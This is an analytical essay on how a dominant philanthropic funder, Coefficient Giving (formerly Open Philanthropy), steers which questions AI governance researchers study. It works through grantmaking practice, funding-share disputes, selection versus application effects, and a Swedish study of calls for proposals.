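# How a dominant funder shapes research questions without giving instructions, with AI governance as the main case

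## What a dominant funder is, and how AI governance came to have one

Whoever pays for research has some say in what researchers study. Often this influence is explicit, as when a ministry orders a report or a company pays for a drug trial. Sociologists and economists of science also study a less visible effect, in which researchers are free to choose their questions but still drift toward the funder's interests. The drift should be strongest where a single funder pays for most of the work. One such field may be AI governance, the study and design of the norms, policies, laws and institutions that affect how people develop and use AI. The field's largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

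A hypothetical political scientist studies how city governments buy AI software, and her contract ends in fourteen months. Her most likely source of new money is a foundation whose staff have written for years that they worry mostly about catastrophes from future AI systems. She writes to a grantmaker there, who is friendly and asks whether anything she knows about cities would apply to a national government buying a far more powerful system. She hasn't considered this before, but after a weekend's thought she finds it interesting and sends a proposal in two parts, one on cities and one on the national question. The grantmaker prefers the second part and suggests a budget that would let her hire an assistant for it. Two years later she has three papers on national procurement and none on cities, though nobody at the foundation told her what to work on.

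She is hypothetical, but what happens around her is ordinary. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* says that internal discussions occasionally lead to substantial revisions of a proposal, such as narrowing its focus or adding money for a new hire. A 2026 recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes proposals that arrive from outside and then get "some creative steering and reshaping by the investigator."

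A researcher's decision about which questions to work on is called problem choice. Here, "influence without direction" means that a funder's money changes someone's problem choice without the funder giving any instruction. Whether a funder had this influence depends on what the researcher would have done without the money. If the political scientist would have dropped the cities anyway, the foundation paid for her work but didn't influence her choice. Influence isn't necessarily bad. The national question may well matter more, and she may be glad that someone raised it.

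A dominant funder can change what people work on without ever hearing of them. In a reply to *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024), by Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handled AI governance, a commenter called Jason imagined a John Doe who learns that the main funder won't fund the niche he cares about. Doe might then give up direct work on the problem, take an ordinary job and donate part of his salary, leaving one person fewer working on that niche.

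A dominant funder is one whose withdrawal would end a large share of a field's posts or projects because no one else would replace the money. A funder's share of spending is a clue to dominance, but one also has to ask who would step in. A foundation that pays for 70 percent of a field isn't dominant in this sense if three governments would take over its grants, while one that pays for 40 percent may be if all the other funders have already committed what they have.

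### Who pays and who decides

In AI governance, the people who own the money and the people who choose the grants work in different organizations. Most of the money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has given away more than $5 billion and has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. It relies on Coefficient Giving to find and vet grants. Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017).

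Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) presented the new name as part of a plan to advise many donors and to open its program areas to them as shared funds. Many outsiders had thought Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were the same organization, which Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* calls a fair assumption given the history, though no longer quite true. The two remain close. Tuna chairs the board of the company that employs the grantmakers, and Moskovitz sits on it, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*. In 2025 Open Philanthropy said the couple still funded most of its grantmaking and operating costs.

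Coefficient Giving has open calls, but it finds most of its grantees itself. A grant usually starts when a grantmaker, also called a program officer or investigator, notices a person or organization and arranges a talk. If the talk goes well, the investigator writes a short note to senior colleagues. If they agree that the idea deserves a closer look, the investigator asks what the work is, why it would matter, what could go wrong, and what the applicant would do with grants of different sizes. This investigation typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. The investigator then makes the case in writing to a manager and senior leadership, who approve or refuse the grant, often within two weeks.

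Coefficient Giving then sends a formal recommendation to a body that can pay, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or a donor-advised fund (a charitable account whose owner proposes gifts from it), and that body does its own legal checks. More than 99.5 percent of the grants that reached this point have been paid. Afterward the investigator checks in with the grantee, commonly every six months. If the grant is eligible for renewal, the whole inquiry starts again, with more attention to what the grantee has done since.

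Grantmakers who know what a donor dislikes have little reason to spend three months on a proposal that the donor will turn down, so the 99.5 percent figure doesn't show that the donor is a rubber stamp. It does show that proposals fail early, in talks between one investigator and a few colleagues. That circle has been getting smaller, and by September 2026 a typical grant needed active sign-off from just one person besides the investigator, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Under the rules in Coefficient Giving's *Our Grantmaking So Far*, program officers can also put up to 10 percent of their grantmaking into "discretionary" grants that skip most of the usual approval. None of this is sinister, and applicants generally like fast answers. But two people's tastes affect a field with one dominant funder much more than a field with ten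 comparable funders, where other grantmakers' tastes would offset theirs.

Grants also differ in how much they restrict the recipient. A project grant pays for specified work. Open Philanthropy, for example, once recommended $35,000 for research activities at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. General support can be spent as the organization chooses. In April 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, received $11,510,081 in general support to cover two years (Good Ventures, *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, 2025). Good Ventures also lists two general support grants, totaling $2,995,207, to GovAI, a research institute that also trains people for the field. General support removes the budget line that names a question, but it doesn't end the funder's influence, because the funder still chose the organization with some idea of what it would do, and the money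 still runs out on a known date.

### From a few named researchers to a funded field

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written around the end of 2020, opens with the collapse of the Soviet Union. In 1991 two foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, paid for a task force on what would happen to the Soviet nuclear arsenal. Its report reached US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who that year introduced the law under which the United States helped dismantle more than 7,600 warheads. The story was meant as inspiration, and it suggests that the funder hoped for similar successes, in which a small amount of expert work, done early, changes what a government does about a catastrophic risk.

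The same document lists all 37 grants since 2015 that Open Philanthropy made at least partly for AI governance. Five date from 2015 and 2016, and only one of those was almost wholly about governance, a grant to George Mason University for the economist Robin Hanson. In the next two years Open Philanthropy gave money to Yale and then Oxford for the political scientist Allan Dafoe, to UCLA for two legal scholars, and to a Washington think tank for the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig. The entries often name a person, which suggests how few people there were to fund. In 2019 Open Philanthropy funded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a new policy institute at Georgetown University. The list has 17 entries for 2020, 14 of them almost wholly about governance, and the recipients include several Washington think tanks, Stanford and the World Economic Forum. Because the list leaves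 out anyone who worked on AI policy with other money, it shows how one funder's portfolio grew rather than how the whole field did.

It was also narrower in subject. Open Philanthropy defined AI governance broadly, but said its grants in the field would focus on "transformative AI" (software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did), and especially on its catastrophic risks. Grantees did not have to share this concern. Much of the money would go to work on nearer and more tractable problems, provided the grantmakers thought it improved the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI. The funder noted that relatively few people in AI governance shared its focus. So a funder with a minority interest was becoming a major source of money in the field, and it would judge work on many topics by how well it served that interest.

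In a footnote to the document, Open Philanthropy gives the arithmetic behind one of its preferences. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 60 percent chance of doing nothing and a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit. Now suppose a third of the failures do harm. The grant has a 40 percent chance of doing nothing, a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, and still a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value drops to 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit. Open Philanthropy called doubt about whether a success would help or hurt "sign uncertainty," and saw a lot of it in AI governance. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might let countries with lower safety standards take the lead.

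A project to push for tighter regulation therefore looks half as good as an equally promising project that can't backfire, while research into whether regulation would do good or harm looks attractive because it might settle the question. Open Philanthropy drew roughly this conclusion. It favored research on which goals were worth pursuing, advocacy for the few goals it had come to trust, training for new people, and advice to governments and companies. Even if the reasoning is sound, an advocate of regulation in 2020 would have found the largest funder lukewarm for reasons unrelated to the quality of the proposal.

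The sums have since grown much larger. The AI governance team issued its first open call in 2024, on six subjects. In 2026 its head, Muehlhauser, and a colleague recommended a single three-year renewal of $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. That was more than double what the funder had given Epoch in the previous four years.

### How much of the money comes from one place

People in the field tend to quote a figure of 95 percent for Good Ventures' share of the giving that Open Philanthropy influences. The figure comes from an argument on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. On 14 November 2024 Oliver Habryka, who has since announced a grant program called Lightcone Commons, told Luke Muehlhauser (who posts as lukeprog) that the share was, and would probably remain, at least 95 percent. Five days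 later Muehlhauser replied that this wasn't true, "including specifically for my team."

Habryka then offered to bet and explained the count, which covered all of Open Philanthropy's causes, from malaria to AI. It excluded any grant that another donor would have made without Open Philanthropy's advice, since the organization could hardly claim to have influenced it. On this basis, Habryka's median estimate for 2024 was 95 percent. Habryka conceded that the share could be substantially lower for AI governance, and admitted to having much less visibility there. Muehlhauser gave neither a percentage nor a method. In his original post, he had written that more than 20 other donors took the organization's advice, and that such donors had given tens of millions of dollars within a year to groups working on catastrophic risks, so he was presumably counting all the money that followed a recommendation.

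A figure published four months later narrows the gap. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, put funders other than Good Ventures at about 15 percent of what Open Philanthropy "raised or directed" in 2024, again across all causes. That leaves about 85 percent for Good Ventures. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how the Lead Exposure Action Fund is counted, so both numbers can be honest. The fund raised $104 million in 2024 to spend on lead poisoning over four years, and Muehlhauser had pointed to what seems to be this fund. Habryka subtracted the fifth that came from Good Ventures, spread the rest over four years, gave Open Philanthropy half the credit, and arrived at about $10 million a year, compared with some $600 million a year from Good Ventures. If the whole fund is instead counted in the year it was raised, it could account for most of Berger's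 15 percent. By 2025 the outside share had risen further. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reported over $200 million from other donors out of more than $1 billion, or roughly 20 percent.

For a researcher in AI governance, the dispute over how much of Open Philanthropy's influence runs through Good Ventures matters less than how much of the field's money runs through Open Philanthropy. There seems to be no published figure for that. The closest source is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026 that covers all of AI safety, including technical research, and describes many of its numbers as best guesses. It lists $400 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, which is between 72 and 74 percent of the total for all the funders listed, depending on how one dates two small entries. Its forecast for 2026 is $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, about 56 percent of the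 total. These shares are rough because some money is counted twice when funders give to one another, and because the list leaves out governments, universities and companies, all of which pay for some work on AI policy.

Coefficient Giving's own figures also show its spending rising. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it was on track for more than $1 billion. It did not report governance spending separately. Its estimated share of funding has nevertheless fallen, because other funders are growing too. The largest of them in the digest's forecast for 2026 are Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises wealthy donors ($350 million), the OpenAI Foundation ($250 million) and Macroscopic ($100 million). Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away money from the Skype co-founder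 Jaan Tallinn, are smaller.

If Coefficient Giving left AI governance, some of these funders would try to replace it, but their priorities differ. Schmidt Sciences pays mainly for academic science, and the OpenAI Foundation's program on AI lists biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people, none of which obviously covers a think tank on international agreements. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving called itself and Good Ventures "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and asked other donors to enter the field and correct its blind spots. It also said that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money from any one source, so a dollar from another donor can let them accept about a dollar more from Good Ventures. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* gives the scarcity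 of outside money as one reason why good organizations still have gaps in their budgets. Coefficient Giving is therefore very probably a dominant funder of AI governance, on the definition above, though the new funding in 2026 makes this less certain than it was a year earlier.

A dominant funder's money can influence which problems researchers choose in several ways, described here in the order a researcher would meet them. The funder publishes a call for proposals and chooses among the applicants. Its fellowships and courses shape newcomers, and its grantmakers give advice along with the money. Later, the grant comes up for renewal, some topics and criticisms begin to seem unwise, and eventually a whole career may depend on one source. At every stage, influence is hard to distinguish from agreement, because the researcher and the funder may simply want the same questions answered. That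 difficulty has to be addressed first.

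## Telling a funder's influence apart from shared opinion

Suppose a count of papers found that most AI governance research now studies catastrophic risks from future systems, which was still a minority interest around 2020. The count alone wouldn't show that the money made the difference. It would come out the same if Open Philanthropy had never changed anyone's mind and had only paid people who already agreed with it, or if the money had made no difference because researchers and grantmakers had watched the same AI systems improve and drawn the same conclusion. The researchers may even have persuaded the funder. Luukkonen (2014), in *Universities, Funding Systems, and the Renewal of the Industrial Knowledge Base*, points out that some academics help shape funders' programs, so a match between a program and its grantees may have started with the grantees.

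### The comparison that matters

To show that a funder influenced research, one has to compare what people studied with what they and their field would have studied with different funding or none. Nobody can observe what they would have studied. In *Governing Science*, a review of research on how policy and funding shape the content of science, Gläser and Laudel (2016) find this problem in every study of such influence, whether or not the researchers admit it.

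Comparing a foundation's grant with no money can also give a different answer from comparing it with another donor's money. If the foundation had refused the political scientist who dropped city governments for national procurement, and no one else had funded her, she might have left research when her contract ended. She would then have written no papers on cities either, so by this comparison the foundation didn't reduce research on cities. But with the same sum from a donor who didn't mind which half of her proposal she pursued, she might have written three papers on cities. Judging whether the field is better off for having the foundation requires the first comparison, and judging whether the foundation steers research requires the second.

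A common shortcut is to compare research before and after the money arrived. In 1989 Spain began to raise the salaries of academics who published enough articles in international journals, and Spain's output of such articles then grew unusually fast. Jiménez-Contreras and colleagues attributed the growth to the scheme, but Osuna and colleagues later found a similar increase among researchers it didn't cover. Gläser and Laudel cite this case as a warning, because many other things changed in Spanish science in those years and no one could rule them all out as causes.

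Topics are harder to track than article counts, partly because researchers change topics even without a funder's influence. Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical researchers for *Why researchers change direction* and found that changes of direction between grant and publication were common. Some followed a failure, a chance discovery or a new collaboration, and several interviewees mentioned malaria researchers whose institutions had moved them to COVID. Most of these changes are probably small. Lab Manager's *Advancing the Science of Science* reports that the computer scientist Boleslaw Szymanski and his team found that most scientists' interests shift gradually over a career, with more of each new topic carried over than replaced. A small change in a grantee's topic after an award is therefore normal. Ordinary drift is unlikely to explain dozens of people moving to one funder's subject within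 a year or two, but a shared reaction to some event may.

Better evidence comes from restrictions that bind some researchers and not others. In 2001 the Bush administration limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to existing lines, but didn't restrict other funding. Furman and colleagues, whose study Gläser and Laudel discuss, found that American research with these cells declined until 2003 and then recovered. The recovery came from international collaborations and from elite universities, which had easy access to non-federal money. In France, researchers needed legal permission whoever was paying, and Brunet and Dubois found that the work there stayed smaller and more scattered than in Britain. These countries differ in many other ways, and a law isn't a funder's preference. Still, the contrast suggests that a restriction matters most to researchers who have no other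 way to pursue their question, and a dominant funder puts researchers in that position. One could look for the same pattern within AI governance by comparing people who have a university salary with people whose whole salary comes from one foundation.

Having several funders doesn't necessarily free researchers from a dominant funder's influence. *Changing Funding Arrangements and the Production of Scientific Knowledge* (Gläser and Serrano Velarde, 2018) argues that researchers adapt to all the funding on offer, not to one source at a time. The other funders may set conditions of their own, or they may have the same priorities. In Denmark, public and private funders largely favor the same few research areas, according to *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain* (Kladakis, Aagaard and Hansen, 2022). For AI governance, the number of new funders therefore matters less than whether any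 of them would pay for research on the questions that Coefficient Giving declines to fund.

### Three effects that a simple count mixes together

A funding effect is the change that receiving a grant causes in a researcher's topics. An application effect is the change that preparing an application causes, whether or not the application succeeds. A selection effect is a change in the field's mix of topics that can occur without anyone changing their mind, because the funder pays people who already hold certain views and some of the others leave.

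Their sizes can be very different, as an invented example shows. A field has 100 researchers whose money is about to run out. Forty study catastrophic risks from AI, and 60 study its present uses. A new funder that prefers the first subject invites applications, and all 100 apply. While writing their proposals, 10 of the 60 switch to catastrophic risks, so the applicants are now evenly split. The funder picks 36 people who study catastrophic risks and 4 who study present uses, and 2 of those 4 switch after the money arrives. Of the 60 rejected applicants, 14 study catastrophic risks and 46 study present uses. Half of each group find other support, and the rest leave the field. Of the 70 people who remain, 45 study catastrophic risks, so the subject's share has risen from 40 to 64 percent.

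If nobody in the example switched topics, the funder would still pick 36 and 4, half of the rejected applicants would still leave, and catastrophic risks would end up with 38 of the remaining 70 people, or 54 percent. That 14-point rise is the selection effect. Including the 10 people who switched while applying brings the share to 61 percent, and the 2 who switched after their awards add the last 3 points. An evaluator who compared the grantees' topics before and after the award would find that 2 of the 40 had changed subject, and might well report that the funder had hardly any influence.

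Shared events can make a funder's influence look larger than it is. If news about AI would have made the same 10 people in the example switch anyway, their switch isn't an application effect. The subject would have reached 50 percent with no funder, so the funder's influence is 14 points instead of 24.

Each effect calls for a different group to compare with:

- **Funding effect.** Compare winners with applicants who narrowly missed, using their topics before they applied and after the decision. If the winners move toward the funder's subjects and the near misses don't, the grant itself probably did something.
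- **Application effect.** Here the rejected applicants are no use as a control group, because they wrote proposals too. One needs similar researchers who never applied, and several years of their earlier work, since people who answer a call may already have been heading toward its subject. (Studies that measure topic change after calls for proposals use versions of this design.)
- **Selection effect.** Follow the people who leave and the people who arrive. If individuals mostly keep their topics while the field's mix changes, selection is the likely cause, and theorists have modeled how this can happen.

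The people who leave are the hardest to find. The imaginary John Doe would appear in publication data only as someone who stopped publishing, if he had published at all. Funders seldom name the applicants they turn down. Gläser and Laudel found only hints about what happens to researchers who need grants and can't win any. One hint was that some carry on with cheaper and less reliable work.

### How researchers choose their problems

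Sociologists who have watched scientists at work repeatedly report that scientists have a lot of freedom to choose problems. A funder can get a question into a paper only through someone who decides to work on it. Gläser and Laudel therefore describe researchers as "obligatory points of passage" for any outside influence. On their account, money first changes a researcher's situation. The researcher then weighs the new situation along with equipment, past work, colleagues' interests and career prospects, and chooses a problem that looks "do-able," a term Gläser and Laudel take from the sociologist Joan Fujimura. Whether a problem is do-able depends partly on whether someone will fund it. Because it also depends on these other factors, the same offer of money can have quite different results.

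Their review cites a study by Leydesdorff and Gauthier of how Dutch and Canadian scientists responded to national programs for priority subjects. The Dutch, who had more unrestricted funding, used the programs to expand work on the chosen subjects, while the Canadians used theirs to keep existing lines of research going. This is surprising, because one might expect scientists with less spare money to follow the priorities more closely. The Canadians took the money because they needed it, but that also gave them a reason to spend it on what they were already doing. Sociologists use the term "window dressing" for a related habit, in which a researcher writes the application in the funder's terms and then does much the same work as before.

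Gläser and Serrano Velarde, introducing a collection of later studies, draw nearly the opposite lesson. They write that a grant's contract controls the work more when the research organization has less money of its own. Both lessons may be right, depending on how closely the funder supervises the work. A scientist can redirect a loosely supervised grant toward an old project, but that is harder for a think tank whose grantmaker follows its work closely.

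Researchers tend to say that funding plays a modest role in their choice of topics when they are asked directly. Luukkonen and colleagues interviewed 80 leaders of research groups, 59 in Finland and 21 in Britain, in fields from computer science to archaeology. The leaders most often said that they chose topics in response to scientific developments and talks with colleagues. Funding opportunities mattered less, and university management hardly mattered. Some leaders, however, changed topics frequently as opportunities came up, and others kept several lines of research going so that at least one would be fundable at any time.

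Luukkonen concedes that the findings may understate the effect of funding because most of these people were professors with secure jobs who had already won competitive funding. A junior researcher on a fourteen-month contract might answer differently. Gläser and Laudel also caution that people who are asked in a survey how a policy changed their work give their theories about the cause. The political scientist, asked why she moved to national procurement, could truthfully say that she found it interesting, even if funding had influenced her choice. Gläser and Laudel have more faith in long interviews that go through the research itself.

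Luukkonen and Duncan Thomas went further in a 2016 paper, arguing that researchers and funders meet in a "negotiated space." Kladakis and colleagues quote them as writing that "topic selection is by and large an outcome of researchers' preferences." A funder's wishes, and the luck of winning or losing a grant, have more effect on how researchers carry out the work. On this view, a foundation would rarely get a researcher to stop studying procurement, but it might well get her to write short policy memos with a partner in Washington instead of spending two years interviewing officials.

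The way people study a question limits the answers they can find. Kleinman and Suryanarayanan's work on the sudden collapse of honeybee colonies, which Gläser and Laudel also review, gives an example from regulation. The standard tests looked for doses of a single insecticide that would kill an individual bee. They could not detect harm to a colony from doses too low to kill, however many tests were funded.

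The idea of a negotiated space also doesn't rule out a funder having a large effect on a field. In the invented example, selection alone adds 14 percentage points to the share of research on catastrophic risks, even though everyone still studies exactly what they prefer. Luukkonen and Thomas describe how researchers choose what to study, but a dominant funder also affects which researchers remain in the field to make those choices.

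Scientists who benefit from a funder's selection sometimes notice it. Kladakis and colleagues interviewed ten biomedical scientists at the University of Copenhagen. Five belonged to an ordinary department where money was tight, and five worked in two centers funded mainly by ten-year grants from a private foundation. The scientists described considerable pressure to adapt their research, though the degree varied widely. Those in the centers acknowledged that they owed their position partly to working in areas that the big funders favored, and not only to talent. Kladakis and colleagues don't claim to show that funding caused the differences, since they had only ten interviews and no way to judge who was the better scientist. But the center scientists' remark is what one would expect if funders were selecting scientists partly by research area.

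### Why disclosure rules miss most of this

Open interference is much easier to recognize. *He who pays the piper calls the tune* (McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues, 2021) surveyed researchers behind 208 published trials of health programs, on subjects such as diet, exercise, sexual health, smoking and drug use. Of the 104 who responded, 98 answered the relevant questions, and 18 of those (18 percent) reported that the funder had tried to influence the trial's findings or their publication. The most common of the seven kinds of interference listed in the survey, at 9 percent, was reluctance to publish results that the funder considered unfavorable. Some funders asked for different conclusions or delayed a report until a more convenient time, such as after an election, and a few tried to discredit members of the research team.

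The true figure could be from 9 to 59 percent, depending on what happened to the authors who didn't respond. It could be higher still, since the sample would not have included a trial that a funder had completely suppressed. No one whose money came only from industry or only from philanthropy reported any interference, but this is weak evidence that those funders don't interfere. Buckley (2022), in *Stakeholder controls and conflicts in research funding and publication*, points out that McCrabb and colleagues don't report how many grants of each type the respondents held, so there may have been very few.

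In all seven kinds of interference, a funder does something to a researcher, who can notice it and object. The existing remedies depend on that. Journals ask authors to name their funders and declare conflicts of interest, and universities have codes of conduct and ethics committees. McCrabb and colleagues want journals to also require authors to disclose the conditions of their funding. Buckley proposes national registries of documented cases, which researchers could consult before they apply for funding.

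The political scientist would answer "not at all" to all seven questions. Her papers could carry an honest statement that the foundation paid for the work and had no say in its methods, findings or publication. A reader would learn who funded the papers on national procurement, but nothing about the papers on cities that she didn't write. Rejected applicants who leave the field have nothing to attach a disclosure to. Where one funder pays for most of a field, its name appears on too many papers to help a reader tell them apart. Disclosure still helps people study the problem because it shows who received money and when, but it can't provide the comparison.

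The table sorts some signs that people might cite as evidence of influence. Even the stronger signs could have other explanations, and they are more convincing together than alone.

| Sign | Strength | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Grantees study the funder's favorite questions | Weak | They already did, or both sides reacted to the same events |
| A researcher's topic shifts after a grant | Weak | Chance findings, failures, new collaborators, ordinary drift |
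| Proposals use the funder's vocabulary | Weak | Window dressing |
| Grantees say that the money did, or didn't, change their topic | Weak | People are often wrong about why they chose something |
| Winners move toward the funder's subjects and near misses don't | Stronger, for a funding effect | The funder spotted people who were about to move |
| Rejected applicants move too, while similar people who never applied stay put | Stronger, for an application effect | Applicants were already heading that way |
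| Individuals keep their topics, but those who leave worked on different questions from those who stay | Stronger, for a selection effect | Those who left had better offers elsewhere |
| The funder changes its priorities, and researchers with no other source of money shift more than those who have one | Stronger, for influence in general | The two groups differ in seniority or field |

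## Calls for proposals: how naming subjects moves applicants, including those who are refused

A researcher often first encounters a funder through a request for proposals (RFP), a published call that names the subjects on which the funder wants applications. To apply, she checks whether her subject is on the list, learns how the funder will judge proposals, perhaps reads what the funder recommends, and writes a research plan. Even if the funder then turns down nearly everyone, all the applicants have already spent hours or weeks thinking about their field in the funder's terms.

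### How the AI governance call worked

The call that Open Philanthropy issued on AI governance in 2024 stayed open, with pauses possible, until January 2026, when staff turned to seeking out projects themselves. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* named six subjects:

- technical AI governance, such as testing what AI models can do, governing the computing power behind them, and protecting trained models from theft
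- government policy, worked out in enough detail for policymakers to debate it and put it into practice
- policies for the companies that build the most advanced models, such as outside audits, incident reports and "red lines"
- international governance, especially cooperation among the most important states
- law, including liability and antitrust
- "strategic analysis and threat modeling," which includes research on how AI might cause a catastrophe and how fast it might advance

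A lawyer, an engineer and a former diplomat could each find a suitable subject on the list, and Open Philanthropy was willing to consider exceptional proposals on other subjects. But it was not seeking any AI governance work that was unlikely to have major relevance to global catastrophic risks. A study of who is liable when a chatbot helps someone make a biological weapon would presumably have qualified under law, but a similar study of hiring software that turns away older applicants presumably wouldn't. The version of Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* online when the call closed still had the same six subjects and the same exclusion.

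The funder judged applications on six main criteria. Theory of change, track record and strategic judgment counted most at the first stage. A theory of change is an account of how a project's activities would lead to the result a charity wants. Here the funder had already chosen the result, which was to make a global catastrophe from transformative AI less likely or less severe.

Suppose the political scientist who studies how cities buy AI software had found this call before she met any grantmaker. She would have needed to explain, step by step, how her research could reduce the risk of catastrophe. It wouldn't have helped to write that nobody knows how cities choose their vendors, though that is a good reason to study them. Perhaps national governments will repeat cities' mistakes when they buy far more powerful systems, and perhaps better contracts would keep a dangerous system out of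 use. Once she had written this down, she could see that a study of national procurement would reach the funder's goal in fewer steps. She might well have rewritten the proposal before anyone at the foundation read it.

In judging applicants' strategic judgment, Open Philanthropy looked more at the person than at the plan. It valued people who make careful decisions under uncertainty, show "reasoning transparency" (roughly, making clear how confident they are and why) and are "scope sensitive" (giving more weight to a problem that affects more people). An applicant could have all these qualities and reject every one of the funder's conclusions. Still, someone who is scope sensitive and sees even a small chance that AI will kill everyone will tend to rank that risk above almost any harm that AI does now. The vocabulary also comes more easily to people from effective altruism than to most lawyers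 or political scientists, who may reason just as carefully without using these terms.

Open Philanthropy told applicants that familiarity with "the broad perspective that underpins our grantmaking in AI" would likely improve their odds, but it also said it expected many strong applicants to hold views that differed significantly from those of most of its staff, who also disagreed with one another. The funder suggested eleven readings in a footnote, including *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a review of forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, and a list of research that its own governance team had found valuable. It also gave seven examples of research it might fund, three of them about chips or computing power.

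The advice and the welcome for disagreement were probably both sincere. They are compatible because Open Philanthropy limited the questions applicants could study but left the answers open. It invited work on the strength of the evidence for important claims about AI risk, and work arguing that a current policy proposal was unfeasible or unwise. A researcher who thinks people exaggerate the catastrophic risks could therefore have applied for money to test those claims, but one who would rather study something else could not.

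A foundation with a mission can reasonably exclude some proposals, and saying so openly saves applicants from wasting weeks on hopeless ones. The exclusion matters more when the foundation is dominant. Open Philanthropy's call also extended its terms to other donors' money, because applicants could let its staff share the same materials with donors the staff advised. Open Philanthropy expected those donors to give more than $50 million to this area in 2024, and said that permission to share made funding substantially more likely, even though the donors declined most of what it recommended. Applicants hoping for those donors' money therefore had good reason to write proposals that suited Open Philanthropy.

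The first form was meant to take no more than an hour to complete, and the funder didn't plan to give feedback on most applications. In October 2024 it added that, because staff couldn't keep up, it was now rejecting some applications it would previously have taken further. Without feedback, a refused applicant couldn't tell whether the reason was her subject, her plan or the shortage of staff time. If she blamed the subject, she might choose one closer to the funder's list before applying again.

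### What applicants did after 21 Swedish calls

Outsiders usually can't see who was refused a grant, but the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, an independent foundation for science, engineering and medicine, gave two economists the records of everyone who applied to 21 calls it held between 2011 and 2018. The calls covered subjects such as cybersecurity, systems biology and materials for energy, drew 1,234 applications and led to 152 awards. *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) uses these records to separate the effect of applying from the effect of winning.

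Mancuso and Broström used software to compare the text of each call with the titles and abstracts of scientists' papers. The software grouped words that tend to occur together into 200 topics, so a paper could resemble a call without repeating its exact words. This gave every scientist a yearly similarity score, smoothed over three years, from five years before the call to five years after. They then matched the applicants with scientists in Sweden who were active in the same fields and could have applied but didn't. The matched scientists resembled the applicants in seniority, publication record and similarity to the call in each of the five years before it. They then compared how much each group's score changed after the call.

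Applicants overall moved toward the call by 0.123 standard deviations more than the matched non-applicants, and refused applicants moved by 0.116 more than their own matches. Winners moved no further than refused applicants. The estimated difference between the two groups was −0.016, too small to distinguish from zero.

These shifts are small. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a scientist who started in the middle and moved 0.12 standard deviations would pass about 5 of every 100 colleagues. Funding may also have some effect. Given the standard error of 0.03, the true difference between winners and refused applicants could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.07 to 0.04. That range allows for a modest funding effect, perhaps a third the size of the application effect, but not a large one.

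Mancuso and Broström checked two ways they could have missed a larger effect. Winners didn't publish significantly more than refused applicants, which suggests they didn't use the money to write some papers on the call's subject and many more on other things. That would have lowered their average. The applicants' movement relative to non-applicants also leveled off from about the third year, with no sign of the late surge that would be expected if winners' papers on the subject had been slow to come out.

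The foundation refused 1,082 applications and funded 152. If every applicant moved by the same 0.12 standard deviations, refused applications would account for nearly nine tenths of the total movement. (These figures count applications rather than people, because some scientists applied more than once.) An evaluator who read only the grantees' papers would miss most of that movement, as would a grantmaker who assumed that the foundation influences only the people it funds.

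Mancuso and Broström conclude that the foundation changes science mainly by issuing a call. On their account, scientists develop new ideas and contacts while preparing an application, and pursue some of those ideas whether or not they are funded. The grant works rather like a prize for people who are already well placed. They suggest that funders who accept this view could spend less effort holding grantees to their original plans.

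This conclusion assumes that the refused applicants were not already moving toward the subject. Matching on earlier papers helps, and Mancuso and Broström found no sign that the groups were diverging before the calls. But a paper appears long after its author has had the idea. Suppose a chemist starts working on batteries in the spring, applies to a call on energy materials in the autumn and is refused. Two years later her battery papers come out. In the data she looks exactly like someone the call had moved, though she would have written the same papers without it.

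Mancuso and Broström accept that this may explain part of the result, but expect it to be a small part, since a call on a narrow subject seldom fits work that is already under way. Their own data give some reason to doubt this, because refused applicants also began to publish more papers than the matched non-applicants. Ayoubi and colleagues, whom they cite, found something similar among applicants to a Swiss program, and perhaps preparing a proposal makes people more productive. It seems at least as likely that scientists apply when they are already becoming more productive. In that case they differ from their matches in ways that earlier papers don't reveal, and 0.116 overestimates the effect of applying. Scientists who read the call but didn't apply may also have moved a little toward its subject. The comparison treats them as unaffected, which would bias the estimate downward.

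If self-selection explains half of the movement, the refused applicants still account for nearly nine tenths of what remains. If it explains all of it, the calls changed nobody's direction and only attracted researchers who were already moving toward the named subjects. Comparing winners with refused applicants avoids this problem, since both groups chose to apply, but the result depends on how the panel picked the winners. A panel that favored well-advanced projects would have picked people who were about to finish them and start on something else. Mancuso and Broström suggest that this explains one of their secondary findings, that young male winners tended to move away from the call's subject compared with refused applicants.

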